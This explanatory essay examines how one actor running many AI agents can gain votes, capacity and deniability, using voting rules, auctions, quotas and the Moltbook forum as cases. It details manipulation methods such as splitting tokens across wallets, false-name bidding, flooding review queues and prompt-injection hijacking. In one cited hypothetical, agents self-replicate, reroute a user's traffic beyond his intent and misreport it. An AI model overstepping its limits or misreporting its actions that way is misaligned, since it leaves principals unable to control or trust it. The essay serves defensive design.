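# Attribution and delegated authority when one actor can run many AI agents

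## What changes when one actor can run many AI agents?

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, accounts or messages to reach a goal someone gives it. It chooses each step after looking at the result of the last one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which interact only with their user, and from traditional programs, which need exact instructions. An agent can follow vague instructions and also interacts with the outside world, for instance with a flight-booking site.

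Several commercial agents can now start dozens or hundreds of other agents in response to a single request. Many online systems, including forums, polls, marketplaces and services with per-user limits, treat every account as a separate participant. This worked tolerably well when adding each participant took someone an evening's work. Adding agents takes much less work, so one person or company may be able to use many of them to gain more than its share of influence.

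### One shop owner, fifty-one agents

The owner of a small kitchenware shop might type one sentence asking a purchasing agent to find next season's stock. The agent starts fifty helpers, one for each supplier on the owner's list. The helpers read catalogues, write to sales departments, collect quotes and then stop running.

The owner here is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and who can answer for it. Someone must answer for it because AI agents, as Chan and colleagues point out, are not legal entities. *Delegated authority* is what an agent may do because someone with the right to do it has passed on that permission. Here, it covers asking for quotes and placing orders up to $1,000. *Spawning* is when an existing agent (the parent) creates a new one (the child). The *delegation chain* runs from the owner through the purchasing agent to a helper. A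 helper logs in to a supplier's site with a *credential*, a digital proof of who its holder is or what its holder may do. A *token* is a short-lived credential, and the *issuer* is the body that checks identities and gives out credentials.

The fifty helpers may all run on the same model, but they still count as fifty agents because each instance has its own task, tools and memory, and can behave differently from the others.

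*Attribution* means establishing which agent did something and which principal stands behind it. It usually depends on *identity binding*, which Chan and colleagues describe as checking the identity of a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a licence plate, which ties a car to a driver through a registry. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority each agent receives. A supplier could know whose agent it is dealing with but not whether that agent is authorised to buy $1,000 worth of saucepans.

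Now suppose a marketplace asks its buyers to rate suppliers, and the owner has all fifty-one agents register and vote. This is a *Sybil attack*, in which one actor poses as many participants to gain influence that the system meant to divide among separate actors. John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* described the problem in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store files or run calculations for one another. Such a network protects a file by keeping copies on several machines. If one hostile machine registers under five names, it may hold all five copies, leaving the file unprotected. Douceur distinguished the *entity*, the actual machine, from the *identity*, the name it appears under. He argued that the attack is practically always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities. His colleague Brian Zill suggested the name, after a book about a woman diagnosed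 with dissociative identity disorder.

### Why agents differ from employees and from older bots

Douceur opened his paper with a line from Judith Donath, who wrote about online identity in the 1990s: some claim that a person can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create." Time and energy limited how many personas one person could create, and AI agents remove most of that limit.

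Hiring fifty temporary workers instead would have taken the shop owner weeks and required a payroll, and any of them might have refused an odd instruction or mentioned it to a friend. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists some less obvious differences. Agents work at machine speed, so an error can spread through the whole group before a human steps in. Instances of one specification share its flaws, so if one helper misreads a supplier's currency, the other forty-nine may well do the same. Their identities are also short-lived, and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit does not deter them.

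Bots have run many accounts at once for years, but they were poor at conversation. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how detectors caught "copy-paste" bots because the accounts behaved too much alike to be independent. Language-model agents can vary their wording and posting times, pick up local slang and reply to people. Before such models existed, influence campaigns had to employ people to hold conversations. Russia's Internet Research Agency did so on Twitter in 2016, where one percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues do not attribute that result to technical shortcomings alone, but they treat the case as an example of how cost and pace limit a human-run operation. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) adds that agents, unlike earlier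 scripts and bots, acquire credentials, accumulate context in memory and take irreversible actions.

Agents can also start other agents without a human step in between, though how far this goes depends on the product. OpenAI's coding agent Codex starts subagents only when the user explicitly asks, and by default those subagents cannot start others, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. OpenAI sets this default because deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of new subagents. Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Code, allows three layers of subagents below the main conversation and twenty running at once by default, with no cap on the total over a session, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a separate feature that runs tens to hundreds of subagents in parallel and asks the user to confirm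 the first time it triggers. *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a help page from Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, describes a main agent that decides for itself how to divide work among up to 300 simultaneous subagents, so the shop owner's fifty helpers are well within what current products allow.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on agents and blockchains, puts the marginal cost of duplicating an agent's capabilities near zero. Running the duplicates costs more because each one uses computing time, and Moonshot AI warns that a swarm task uses several times the credit of an ordinary one. But this cost depends on how much work the agents do and hardly at all on how many there are. An agent that compares forty pages of saucepan listings is fairly expensive to run, while one that only holds an account and casts a vote uses almost no computing time. Running costs are therefore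 probably the weakest limit on the number of agents where headcount matters most.

Most people who run many agents want to get work done and don't care how many agents it takes. Anthropic's examples are bug hunts across a large codebase, security audits and software migrations. In one, the developer Jarred Sumner used hundreds of agents to translate Bun, a programming tool, from one language to another. The translation ran to roughly 750,000 lines and took eleven days from first commit to merge. Moonshot AI's examples include a literature review from 40 documents and a search for the leading video creators in 100 niches. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found two dominant uses, internal productivity tools and narrow customer-facing agents under strict guardrails. Outside coding, deliberately coordinated groups of agents were still rare. A flat ban on running many agents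 would therefore mainly affect people like the shop owner on an ordinary day.

### Weight, capacity and deniability

What an actor can gain from numbers depends on what the surrounding system counts, limits or records.

*Weight* is the gain where a system counts participants, as in the supplier ratings. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025), a paper on market design, supplies a compact notation. A map π assigns each identity i to the one principal π(i) who owns it, and an identity is a Sybil if some other identity has the same owner:

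π(i) = π(j) for some j ≠ i

The infiltration rate α is the number of Sybil identities divided by the total number of identities. If the owner runs 51 of the marketplace's 100 agents and 49 other shops run one each, α is 0.51 and the owner wins every majority vote. If votes were counted by principal instead, the owner would have one vote in fifty.

This definition does not depend on intent. Fifty helpers that register with a wholesaler to ask for quotes are also Sybils, but they are harmless because nobody counts requests for quotes. Problems arise when a rule treats each identity as a separate person. The remedy is to count principals instead, for example through *proof of personhood*, which gives each human at most one credential, ideally without revealing who they are. However, *Toward Web 4.0* finds no current standard that guarantees that AI voters are distinct entities.

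Where limits apply per agent, an actor gains *capacity* by running more agents. The owner let the purchasing agent spend $1,000. If each of its fifty helpers receives its own $1,000 limit, the group can spend $51,000, although no single agent has more authority than the owner granted. The remedy is to limit inheritance, mainly through *attenuation*, the rule that each delegation may narrow authority but never widen it. This rule needs care when amounts add up across agents. Fifty helpers can each receive the same permission to read the catalogue, but they must divide a budget or draw on a shared one. Claude Code shares limits on computing use, so a subagent's requests count toward the same usage limits as the user's main conversation.

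Inheritance rules help only where the principal, or a system above the agents, sets the limit. If a supplier sells two discounted mixers per account, fifty-one accounts can buy 102, and the owner's settings may not prevent this. To limit purchases per customer, the supplier again has to count principals. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists a cruder threat, in which an attacker creates many agents to exhaust a service's storage or bandwidth so that other users cannot get in.

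An actor gains *deniability* when nobody can trace an action. The helpers stop running once they have their quotes. If one of them accepted a supplier's terms that the owner now regrets, the owner can disown the deal, and the supplier may have only the name of a program that no longer exists. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) explains that such cases are harder to sort out than with ordinary software because agents are cheap to create, act partly on their own and cross the boundaries between organisations. Common practices make tracing even harder. By figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9 percent of organisations treat agents as separate identities, and 45.6 percent run them on shared API keys, which are in effect passwords for programs. When fifty helpers use one key, the supplier can tell from its log that the shop placed an order, but not which helper placed it.

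The remedy is to trace actions to a principal, but this raises a privacy concern. A small business has good reason not to show its legal identity to every platform its agents use. Chan and colleagues respond that an identity can be bound to an agent without being published. The identity might be visible only to authorised parties, for instance in a legal case, or a counterparty might learn only that some real person is responsible.

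### A malicious owner, an honest owner and a hijacker

The same fifty agents can do the same damage for different reasons, and the remedies work better against some of these causes than others.

A *malicious principal* directs many agents on purpose. Schroeder and colleagues think a single adversary could operate thousands of AI personas. They use the term "malicious AI swarm" only for a group of agents that keeps persistent identities and memory, coordinates toward shared goals while varying tone and content, adapts in real time, needs little human oversight and can work across platforms. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), nobody has yet shown fully autonomous swarms to be in wide use. A person who manages a few hundred accounts with the help of a language model doesn't meet the definition of a swarm, but can still outvote 49 shopkeepers. Limits that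 a malicious principal sets don't protect anyone, so the service, or an issuer it trusts, has to do the counting and tracing.

An *honest principal* can get into trouble when agents exceed their instructions. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes three forms of this: an agent uses a permission it was never given, exceeds its budget or continues after its time has run out. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a hypothetical example. A man taps "Yes" when an app offers to speed up his internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which bring in agents from other companies, and together they route his traffic through a nearby defence contractor's network. Three months later, the FBI comes to his door. Some of the agents no longer exist, the rest report that they stayed within his parameters, and no one claims the agent that approved the routing.

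Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, call tying every AI action to a human principal "thin" identification. They consider it necessary but insufficient, because the principal may not have known what the agents were doing. That seems right for the man in the story. A perfect trace would lead investigators to him but would not establish what he did wrong. Narrow inherited permissions would have helped him more, since a helper authorized only to measure the connection could not have rerouted it. An honest principal also has good reason to set such limits.

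An *outsider* can hijack agents that belong to other people. Otsuka and colleagues describe how an attacker may slip instructions into the text an agent reads, steal its credentials or abuse its tools, all without changing the underlying model. The agent is then a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Developers have partial defences. Claude Code, for example, adds a notice to each subagent's report that instructions inside it carry no authority from the user, and tool calls that follow from the report still go through the usual permission checks. Limiting the authority an agent inherits also helps, because a hijacker gains only what the agent was entitled to do.

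Counting principals protects much less against a hijacker. Suppose fifty shops each have one purchasing agent, and an outsider takes over all fifty agents. When the marketplace checks who is behind each vote, it finds fifty real shop owners, and tracing any single vote leads to one of the victims.

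## Where does a larger number of agents turn into more influence?

The shop owner's 51 agents outvoted 49 shopkeepers because the marketplace gave every account one vote. Other systems weight votes by money or reputation, sell goods by auction, or give each account an allowance. Whether extra agents help in those systems depends on the formula each one uses.

### Votes

Under *quadratic voting*, participants buy votes and pay the square of the number they buy. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. The economists Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl proposed the scheme so that people who care strongly about a question could have more say in it, at a steeply rising price. Ten names that each buy a single vote never reach the steep part. They pay 1 credit apiece, so the same ten votes cost 10 instead of 100. In general, V votes spread evenly over n names cost

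n × (V/n)² = V²/n

In *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, Weyl (2015) looked mainly at groups of people who collude. He estimated that three to seven colluders with extreme preferences could do damage in an unsuspecting population the size of California's. He still thought quadratic voting was fairly safe. Each colluder is tempted to save money by buying fewer votes than agreed, which in one of his calibrated cases raises the necessary group to nearly 100 people, and a group that large would struggle to hide from the authorities. The first safeguard fails when one owner runs fifty agents, because they all spend the owner's money and none gains by buying fewer votes. The second weakens because the owner has no fellow conspirators who might inform the authorities.

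Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) are online bodies in which holders of a digital token vote on shared funds or software changes. Most give one vote per token. Reformers have proposed a rule closely related to quadratic voting, in which a holder's votes equal the square root of their tokens, so someone with 10,000 tokens gets only 100 votes. Under this rule, a holder who splits w tokens evenly among n wallets gets n × √(w/n) = √(nw) votes, which is √n times as many as with one wallet.

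Supporters of the square root replied that transaction fees would make splitting uneconomic. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, put the fees into the calculation. Suppose a holder has A tokens to spend and each wallet costs c tokens to fill and vote with. Spread over n wallets, the tokens yield

n × √(A/n − c) = √(nA − n²c)

votes. This peaks at n = A/2c wallets, where the total is A/(2√c). With 10,000 tokens and a fee of one token per wallet, the best plan is 5,000 wallets holding one token each, for 5,000 votes instead of 100. Doubling the tokens doubles the votes. The fee lowers the number of votes per token, but the square root, which was the whole point of the reform, has dropped out.

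Bennett and colleagues recalculated the ten most recent completed votes at each of five large DAOs under several voting rules. With square-root voting, splitting tokens across wallets in the best way multiplied an attacker's votes by between 1,172 and 4,039. At one of the five, Uniswap, an attacker could have won a vote with $300 million at stake for about $75,000 in tokens and fees. The same money in a single wallet would have bought 1/259 of the votes needed. These calculations concern a rule that reformers want, and they assume an attacker who cares only about voting power.

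Counting votes by the square root of tokens does less harm where the organiser controls who holds an account. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) examines a programme at Optimism, a blockchain project, in which voters cannot spread their votes over many wallets. Two real voters can still raise both their projects' scores by cooperating. If each has 100 tokens and backs only their own favourite project, each project scores √100 = 10. If they agree to split their tokens evenly between the two projects, each project scores √50 + √50, or about 14.1, which is √2 times as high.

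Economists call a rule *false-name-proof* if no participant ever does better by using several names than by acting honestly under one. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) reviews such rules, and the ones available for voting are poor. With two options, the best such rule is to accept a unanimous result and otherwise toss a coin. A second vote from the same person then changes nothing, but if 100 people want A and one wants B, A wins only half the time.

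They also describe a milder rule for cases where each extra name costs something. The organiser draws the winner by lot, and each vote of lead adds one percentage point to the leader's chance, starting from 50 percent, so a lead of 50 is decisive. One more vote is then worth at most 1 percent of the value of winning, and nobody will pay more than that for a name. The rule approaches ordinary majority voting as names become more expensive or the electorate grows, and cheap agents move it further away. If winning is worth $10,000 to the shop owner and an extra account costs $1, each vote can add no more than a hundredth of a percentage point without making extra accounts worth buying. In a marketplace of fifty shops, an option with 49 supporters and one opponent would then win about 50.5 percent of the time.

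### Reputation

A service can instead give newcomers almost no weight and let them earn more. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes such a system for AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base. Each agent starts at a minimum voting weight and can rise to a maximum, based on both its own record and the trust that other agents place in it.

Johnson states a lemma that an adversary with m false names gains at most about m times the minimum weight. Johnson argues that a false name can rise above the minimum by making contributions that honest reviewers accept, but this takes work for every name. A false name can also gain trust from others, but trust flows outward from a few agents that the administrators endorsed at the start. A cluster of false names that vouch only for one another therefore receives no more trust than outsiders send into it.

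Johnson sets no value for the minimum weight. If it is 0.01 and a full member has a weight of 1, then 1,000 new identities together weigh

1,000 × 0.01 = 10

or as much as ten full members. In the supplier ratings, where the owner faced 49 other shops, fifty helpers at this weight would add only half a vote. The owner would need just over 4,800 newcomers to win, which is a large improvement if every account takes an evening to set up.

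Johnson calls the protection weak in the case of agents. The lemma limits what each name adds but not the number of names, and one adversary can create thousands with a short program. The minimum weights of enough names add up to more than the influence of the most trusted members. The protocol also makes newcomers wait before they can review anything, but Johnson considers this a weak barrier against a patient adversary.

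The maximum weight stops any single agent from dominating, but an actor can build up several agents that each stay below it. This requires real contributions, though agents can contribute around the clock, and Johnson acknowledges that whoever has more computing power can earn more reputation. The protocol's scoring may worsen the problem. In Johnson's simulation, a vote counts as correct if it matches the weighted majority, so a coordinated group that gained the majority would improve its own record by voting together.

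Reputation weighting helps against a fixed set of bad participants. Johnson simulated 100 agents, some honest, some malicious and some lazy or broken, and measured what share of the accepted material was good. Removing the reputation weights lowered that share by 3.2 percentage points in the milder scenario, and by 6.9 points in one where only a quarter of the agents were honest. But the population stayed at 100 throughout, so the simulation offers no evidence about what happens when one actor can create many more agents.

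### Auctions

Using extra names can also lower the price a buyer pays. The best-studied case is the *combinatorial auction*, in which bidders may bid on bundles as well as single goods. Such auctions are useful when goods, such as neighbouring broadcasting licences, are worth more together.

The standard payment rule is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, or VCG. The auctioneer picks the combination of bids with the highest total. Each winner then pays for the loss that its presence causes to everyone else:

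payment = (best total for the others if the winner had stayed away) − (total the others get now)

If everyone uses one name, honest bidding is always the best strategy, because what a bidder pays depends only on what the others bid.

Suppose a supplier auctions two lots, one of pans and one of lids. A rival chain wants both or nothing and bids 10 for the pair. The shop owner values each lot at 6, so 12 for both.

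The owner bids 12 under one name and wins. Without the owner, the rival would have received goods worth 10 to it, but now it receives nothing, so the owner pays 10 − 0 = 10.

Next, the owner sends two agents that appear to be unrelated. One bids 6 for the pans and the other bids 6 for the lids. Their bids total 12, which beats the rival's 10, so both win. Without the pans agent, the best result for the others would have been 10, with both lots going to the rival. With it, the others get 6, because they include the lids agent. The pans agent therefore pays 10 − 6 = 4. The lids agent pays 4 by the same reasoning, so the owner pays 8 in total.

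Finally, the two agents bid 10 each. The others could have reached a total of only 10 without the pans agent, and they get 10 with it, all from the lids agent. The pans agent therefore appears to cause no loss and pays 10 − 10 = 0. The lids agent pays 0 for the same reason, so the owner gets both lots for nothing.

| How the owner bids | Each name pays | Total paid | Owner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
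| One name, 12 for the pair | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Two names, 6 each | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Two names, 10 each | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Each agent's bid helps the other agent win. But bidding 10 carries some risk, because if two other buyers had each bid 9 for a different lot, the owner would have paid 18 for goods worth 12. Bidding 6 avoids this risk, since no winner under VCG pays more than its bid.

In this example the goods still go to the person who values them most, but false names can also let someone who values them less win. Conitzer and Yokoo give the case of a bidder who values a pair of items at $80 and faces a rival who values it at $100. By using two names that each bid $80 for one item, the weaker bidder wins both and pays $40 in total. They also describe a bidder who uses a throwaway name to place a high bid that helps a second name, then never pays or collects under the throwaway name. An agent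 whose owner nobody can trace would suit that role well. The usual definition of false-name-proofness does not cover this trick, but most of the known false-name-proof auctions resist it.

A better payment rule cannot fully solve the problem. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, proved that no false-name-proof combinatorial auction always gives the goods to those who value them most. The pans and lids example can illustrate their argument.

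Assume that such an auction exists and that the rival again bids 10 for the pair. Suppose first that two separate shops each bid 8, one for the pans and one for the lids. They should win, because their bids total 16. The pans shop would also have won with a bid just above 2, so the auction can charge it no more than about 2. Otherwise, the shop would have done better by bidding less. The same is true of the lids shop.

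Now suppose a single shop values each lot at 8. By posing as the two shops, it could get both lots for about 4, so a false-name-proof auction must charge it no more than about 4 under its own name. Finally, suppose a shop values each lot at only 4. The goods should go to the rival, since its 10 exceeds the shop's 8. But the shop can claim to value each lot at 8 and get the pair for about 4, half of what the pair is worth to it. The shop gains by lying, which contradicts the assumption.

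VCG is safe in some markets. Yokoo and colleagues show that false names cannot help if new bidders always add less value the more bidders are already there. The example breaks this condition. The pans agent's bid of 6 adds nothing to the best total of 10 when the rival is the only other bidder, but raises it to 12 once the lids agent is present. The condition holds when the goods are substitutes, for instance in a sale of identical saucepans where each buyer values every further pan no more than the last. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that false names also do not help a bidder, whatever its own valuation, if extra goods add less and less to the combined value that all the other bidders can get. However, auctioneers often choose a combinatorial auction because the goods are worth more together.

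Auctions that always protect against bidders using false names have to give up some efficiency. The simplest one sells everything as one bundle to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. Extra names can then only raise the price, but a buyer who wants only some of the items has to buy them all. The Minimal Bundle auction instead gives winners only the items they want and charges each the highest competing bid that includes any of those items. In an example from Conitzer and Yokoo, a bidder pays $70 for two items under one name but $50 plus $70 under two. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) describes another rule that did better in simulations than selling one bundle, though it is not fully efficient either.

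*Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms* (Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues, 2010) shows that, with m goods and under mild assumptions, no false-name-proof auction can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the best possible value. That limit is two thirds for two goods and about 18 percent for ten. Earlier rules guaranteed 1/m or nothing. The paper also presents a rule that reaches the limit when each bidder wants only one particular bundle.

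These are worst cases, and Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta (2014), in *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions*, argue that preventing false-name bids may lose more value than the bids themselves do. They assume a limit α on how many times more valuable a good can become once a bidder holds others. If a licence is worth $1 billion alone and adds $7 billion when the bidder already holds another, α is 7. In equilibrium, VCG then achieves at least 1/(1 + α) of the best possible value despite false names. With α at 7, that is only an eighth, but it does not shrink as the number of goods grows. The false-name-proof auctions known at the time could fall to 1/m of the best value, where m is the number of goods, even when the goods did not complement each other. For α = 7, VCG therefore has the better guarantee once there are more than eight goods.

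That seems a fair argument for keeping VCG when a government is selling spectrum for the public good. It is weaker for a seller who needs the money, because in the last row of the table the lots went to the buyer who valued them most but the supplier earned nothing.

### Quotas and free allowances

When a service sets limits per account, a user can gain by opening more accounts. A translation service might give every account 100 free pages a month and charge 10 cents for each page after that. If the shop owner has 5,000 pages of supplier catalogues to translate in one month, the bill is $490 with one account and zero with fifty. Each extra account saves $10, up to the fiftieth, so opening one is worthwhile if the fees and the value of the owner's time total less than that.

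A free allowance gives small users a discount, but a large user can claim it many times by using many names. Limits that protect others from nuisance can be multiplied in the same way. Johnson's protocol caps the number of disputes each agent may file in a given period, modelled on a Wikipedia rule against repeatedly undoing other people's edits. If the cap is three, one actor with fifty agents can file 150 disputes.

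Two other limits in Johnson's protocol work better against an actor who runs many agents. Only agents with a good record may file disputes, so each of the fifty has to earn that right first. The protocol also caps the total number of disputes per item. Adding agents does not raise this cap, although a hostile group could use up the allowance and leave an honest critic with none. After the last permitted dispute, the protocol freezes the item and refers it to an administrator.

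### Human attention

Some systems do not count submissions but still need a person to read them. A US agency that proposes a rule invites public comments and has to consider the relevant ones, but it doesn't treat them as votes. Moderators, journal editors and software maintainers work through similar queues.

A hypothetical team of five reviewers can handle 200 submissions a day, 40 each, and normally receives 150. If 50 agents each start sending 20 plausible submissions a day, the team receives 1,150 and its backlog grows by 950 a day. If it picks at random, a genuine submission has about a one in six chance of being read on the day it arrives. At 12 minutes each, the agents' daily submissions would take 200 hours to read.

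One agent could have written all 1,000 submissions. Having fifty helps mainly if the queue limits how many each sender can submit or if reviewers would discard a thousand messages from one address. The influence comes from submissions taking less effort to write than to read. Johnson describes one form of this, procedural harassment, in which someone files dispute after dispute to wear down a contributor or keep material out. One of the failures Reid and colleagues list is that systems of many agents can saturate oversight faster than humans can intervene.

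Who gains from flooding a review queue depends on what happens to submissions that nobody reads. Johnson's protocol normally accepts a contribution if no established agent objects within a few hours, so a flood would help bad material get in because reviewers would miss some of it. If unread submissions lapse instead, a flood keeps other people's work out. For contested items that too few reviewers read, Johnson lets whoever runs the system choose whether to accept them, reject them or send them to an arbiter.

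In Johnson's design, AI agents do most of the reviewing and can read faster than people, but a human administrator handles the cases they cannot settle. An actor who wants to exhaust that administrator can deliberately submit such cases. Extra scrutiny for newcomers has a similar drawback, because each submission from a new account then needs more attention.

### Where numbers add little

If voting power is proportional to money or stake, splitting holdings across accounts gains nothing. Someone with 10,000 tokens has 10,000 votes whether the tokens are in one wallet or a thousand, minus the fees for splitting them. This is why most DAOs can allow unlimited anonymous accounts. The drawback is that the rich rule, and often very few of them. Bennett and colleagues cite research showing that only about 5 percent of circulating tokens are used in a typical vote. The square-root proposals were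 meant to fix this, but without identity checks, a wealthy holder can avoid the reduction in voting power by splitting tokens across accounts, while honest small holders are still subject to it.

Adding subagents doesn't give a user more computing use when they all share one limit, as in Claude Code. Extra bidding agents also don't help a buyer when a single good is sold at the second-highest bid, because a second bid from the same buyer can only raise the price that buyer pays.

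Extra agents should also matter little where someone decides on the merits, because a fiftieth copy of an argument adds no new reason to accept it. Fifty agents can search for arguments more widely than one, but finding a better argument is a legitimate way to gain influence.

The protection fails when the decision-maker treats agreement as evidence. If fifty customers independently report a cracked lid, there is good reason to believe that the lids crack. Reports from fifty agents built on one model are weaker evidence because they are not independent, and Johnson points out that this undermines the usual case for trusting a crowd. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their fifty answers is about as informative as averaging two independent ones. A decision-maker who assumes that all fifty are independent will be far too confident, even if no one meant to deceive.

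### When splitting pays

Let B(n) be what a principal gains from a system by using n names, and c the cost of each additional name, including fees, computing time and the expected penalty for getting caught. Using n names instead of one pays if

B(n) − B(1) > (n − 1) × c

In many systems, a single function determines how much influence a principal gains by splitting resources across names. Suppose a name with resources x, such as money or tokens, receives influence f(x). A principal who divides x evenly over n names gets n × f(x/n) instead of f(x). If f is concave, meaning that each further unit of resources adds less influence than the one before, splitting increases the principal's influence, before costs. With 100 tokens and ten names, square-root voting gives 31.6 votes instead of 10. Proportional voting gives 100 either way. Squaring the tokens would discourage splitting, since it gives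 1,000 votes instead of 10,000, but it would favour the rich even more than proportional voting does.

One vote per account is the extreme concave case, because f is 1 no matter how little an account owns. A free allowance is also concave, since it rises with use and then stops. VCG auctions need a separate test because a bidder's payment depends on everyone else's bids. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* analyses an exchange without money, where the advantage of extra identities disappears as the market grows only if every principal's share of all identities shrinks toward zero. An actor who keeps adding agents to hold a fixed share retains some power over prices however large the market becomes.

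AI agents make the most difference to the cost side, and raising c can counter this when the gain is small or has a ceiling. In the translation service, for example, a $10 fee per account would end the scheme. Raising c works much less well where influence keeps growing with the number of names. Bennett and colleagues prove that if any wallet balance at all carries some votes, and each wallet costs a fixed fee, an attacker's votes grow at least in proportion to the budget. A higher fee makes each vote more expensive but doesn't stop this growth. A fee that rose steeply with each additional name could stop it, but the service would need to know which names belong to the same actor in order to charge it.

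## What has been observed of one actor running many agents?

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, came close to the extreme case in which registering another name takes no money or effort. It opened on January 28, 2026. Officially, only agents could post, comment and vote, and they earned a reputation score called karma. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days (Li, 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*), and their posts about consciousness and a crustacean-themed religion made headlines around the world.

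### 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

On January 31, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz looked through the code that Moltbook sends to every visitor's browser and found a database key within minutes, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. Moltbook had not set up the usual access rules, so the key let anyone read and change the whole database. The database held login tokens for 1.5 million agents, the number Moltbook advertised, but listed only about 17,000 owners. Nothing limited how fast someone could register agents, so a simple loop could have created millions. Moltbook also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Moltbook closed the holes within hours of Wiz's first message.

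Dividing the two numbers gives an average of 88 agents per owner. The average would be the same if every owner ran 88 agents, or if 16,999 owners ran one each and the last ran almost 1.5 million. Wiz published no breakdown by owner, and without registration limits the second pattern is plausible. Wiz concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". Most agents may have belonged to fleets, but the average doesn't show that most owners ran one. The 17,000 also counts accounts rather than people, so someone with two email addresses may appear twice.

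Most of the registered agents left no visible trace. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) covers the forum through February 8 and counts 38,830 accounts that posted and 18,285 that commented, after removing posts repeated more than 1,000 times. Even if no account did both, the total is 57,115, less than 4 percent of the 1.5 million registered agents. Li's separate fourteen-day collection contains 55,932 active agents. On these figures, there were two or three active agents per owner. The true ratio was probably lower, since more owners likely joined after Wiz looked.

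The silent accounts could still have voted. One record that Wiz published shows an agent with 502,223 karma and 18 followers. That looks odd, but it doesn't prove that anyone used many accounts to inflate the score, because outsiders could edit parts of the database at the time. Wiz says this open access puts every post, vote and karma score from those days in doubt. The exposed tokens also let anyone post as any agent, so even a perfect list of owners would not establish who wrote a given post that week. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes the result as impersonation at scale and ambiguous identities.

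Among the agents that did post, a few produced most of the material. Researchers often measure this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone contributes equally and 1 if a single participant contributes everything. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found a coefficient of 0.839 for activity in the early period. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 0.746 for posts over 60 days. The median agent in that data posted three times, and the top 1 percent wrote 31.7 percent of all posts. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that the median agent made four contributions and the two busiest made more than 940,000 each.

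These figures are weak evidence about owners. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* notes that human social media are similarly skewed. The figures count agents rather than owners, so an owner with one very busy agent looks more dominant than an owner with fifty moderately busy ones. An agent can also gain influence through its position. *MoltGraph* (2026) lists one agent, linked to a named X account, that maintained seven communities, including those for philosophy, technology and memory.

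### Who was steering the agents?

Li tried to separate agents that ran by themselves from agents that a person was prompting. Most Moltbook agents used a program called OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at set intervals of four hours or more. Regular gaps between posts should therefore point to an agent on its own schedule, and irregular gaps to human prompting. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps by their average length:

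CoV = standard deviation of gaps / mean gap

Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li treats the 15.3 percent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 percent that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest fell in between. Li then looked for the first post on each of six viral topics, such as claims of consciousness, and found that none came from a clearly regular agent.

Irregular timing doesn't prove that a human was involved, since a script that posts in bursts would also look irregular. Timing also showed no significant association with promotional wording or with the profiles of the agents' owners, so Li relies mainly on a natural experiment. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours and every agent had to log in again. Li reports that human-operated agents came back first, since 87.7 percent of the agents posting in the first six hours had irregular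 timing. But Li also reports that the share of agents with regular timing jumped to 47.9 percent over the first few days, which Li attributes to automated agents resuming before their operators returned. These explanations conflict, so the 15.3 percent figure is best read as a rough guess.

The evidence of coordination is better. Four accounts, including EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, wrote 131,399 comments, or 32 percent of those Li analysed, nearly all on one day, February 5. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. They commented on new posts after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters, which may have helped their comments appear near the top.

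Li infers that one person controlled all four accounts. The timing makes a shared script very likely, but the accounts' comments varied more in wording than those of ordinary accounts, which Li concedes is evidence against a single operator. Several people may have been involved, or one person may have varied the prompts on purpose. The 32 percent figure also depends on how many comments were collected. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* counted 1.84 million comments by February 8, about four times as many as Li collected, and 131,399 would be only 7 percent of that total.

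Four accounts were enough, whichever figure is right, because Moltbook had no posting limits to get around. Some users clearly also wanted votes. Li found 118 identical posts offering "Karma for Karma", all from agents with very irregular timing.

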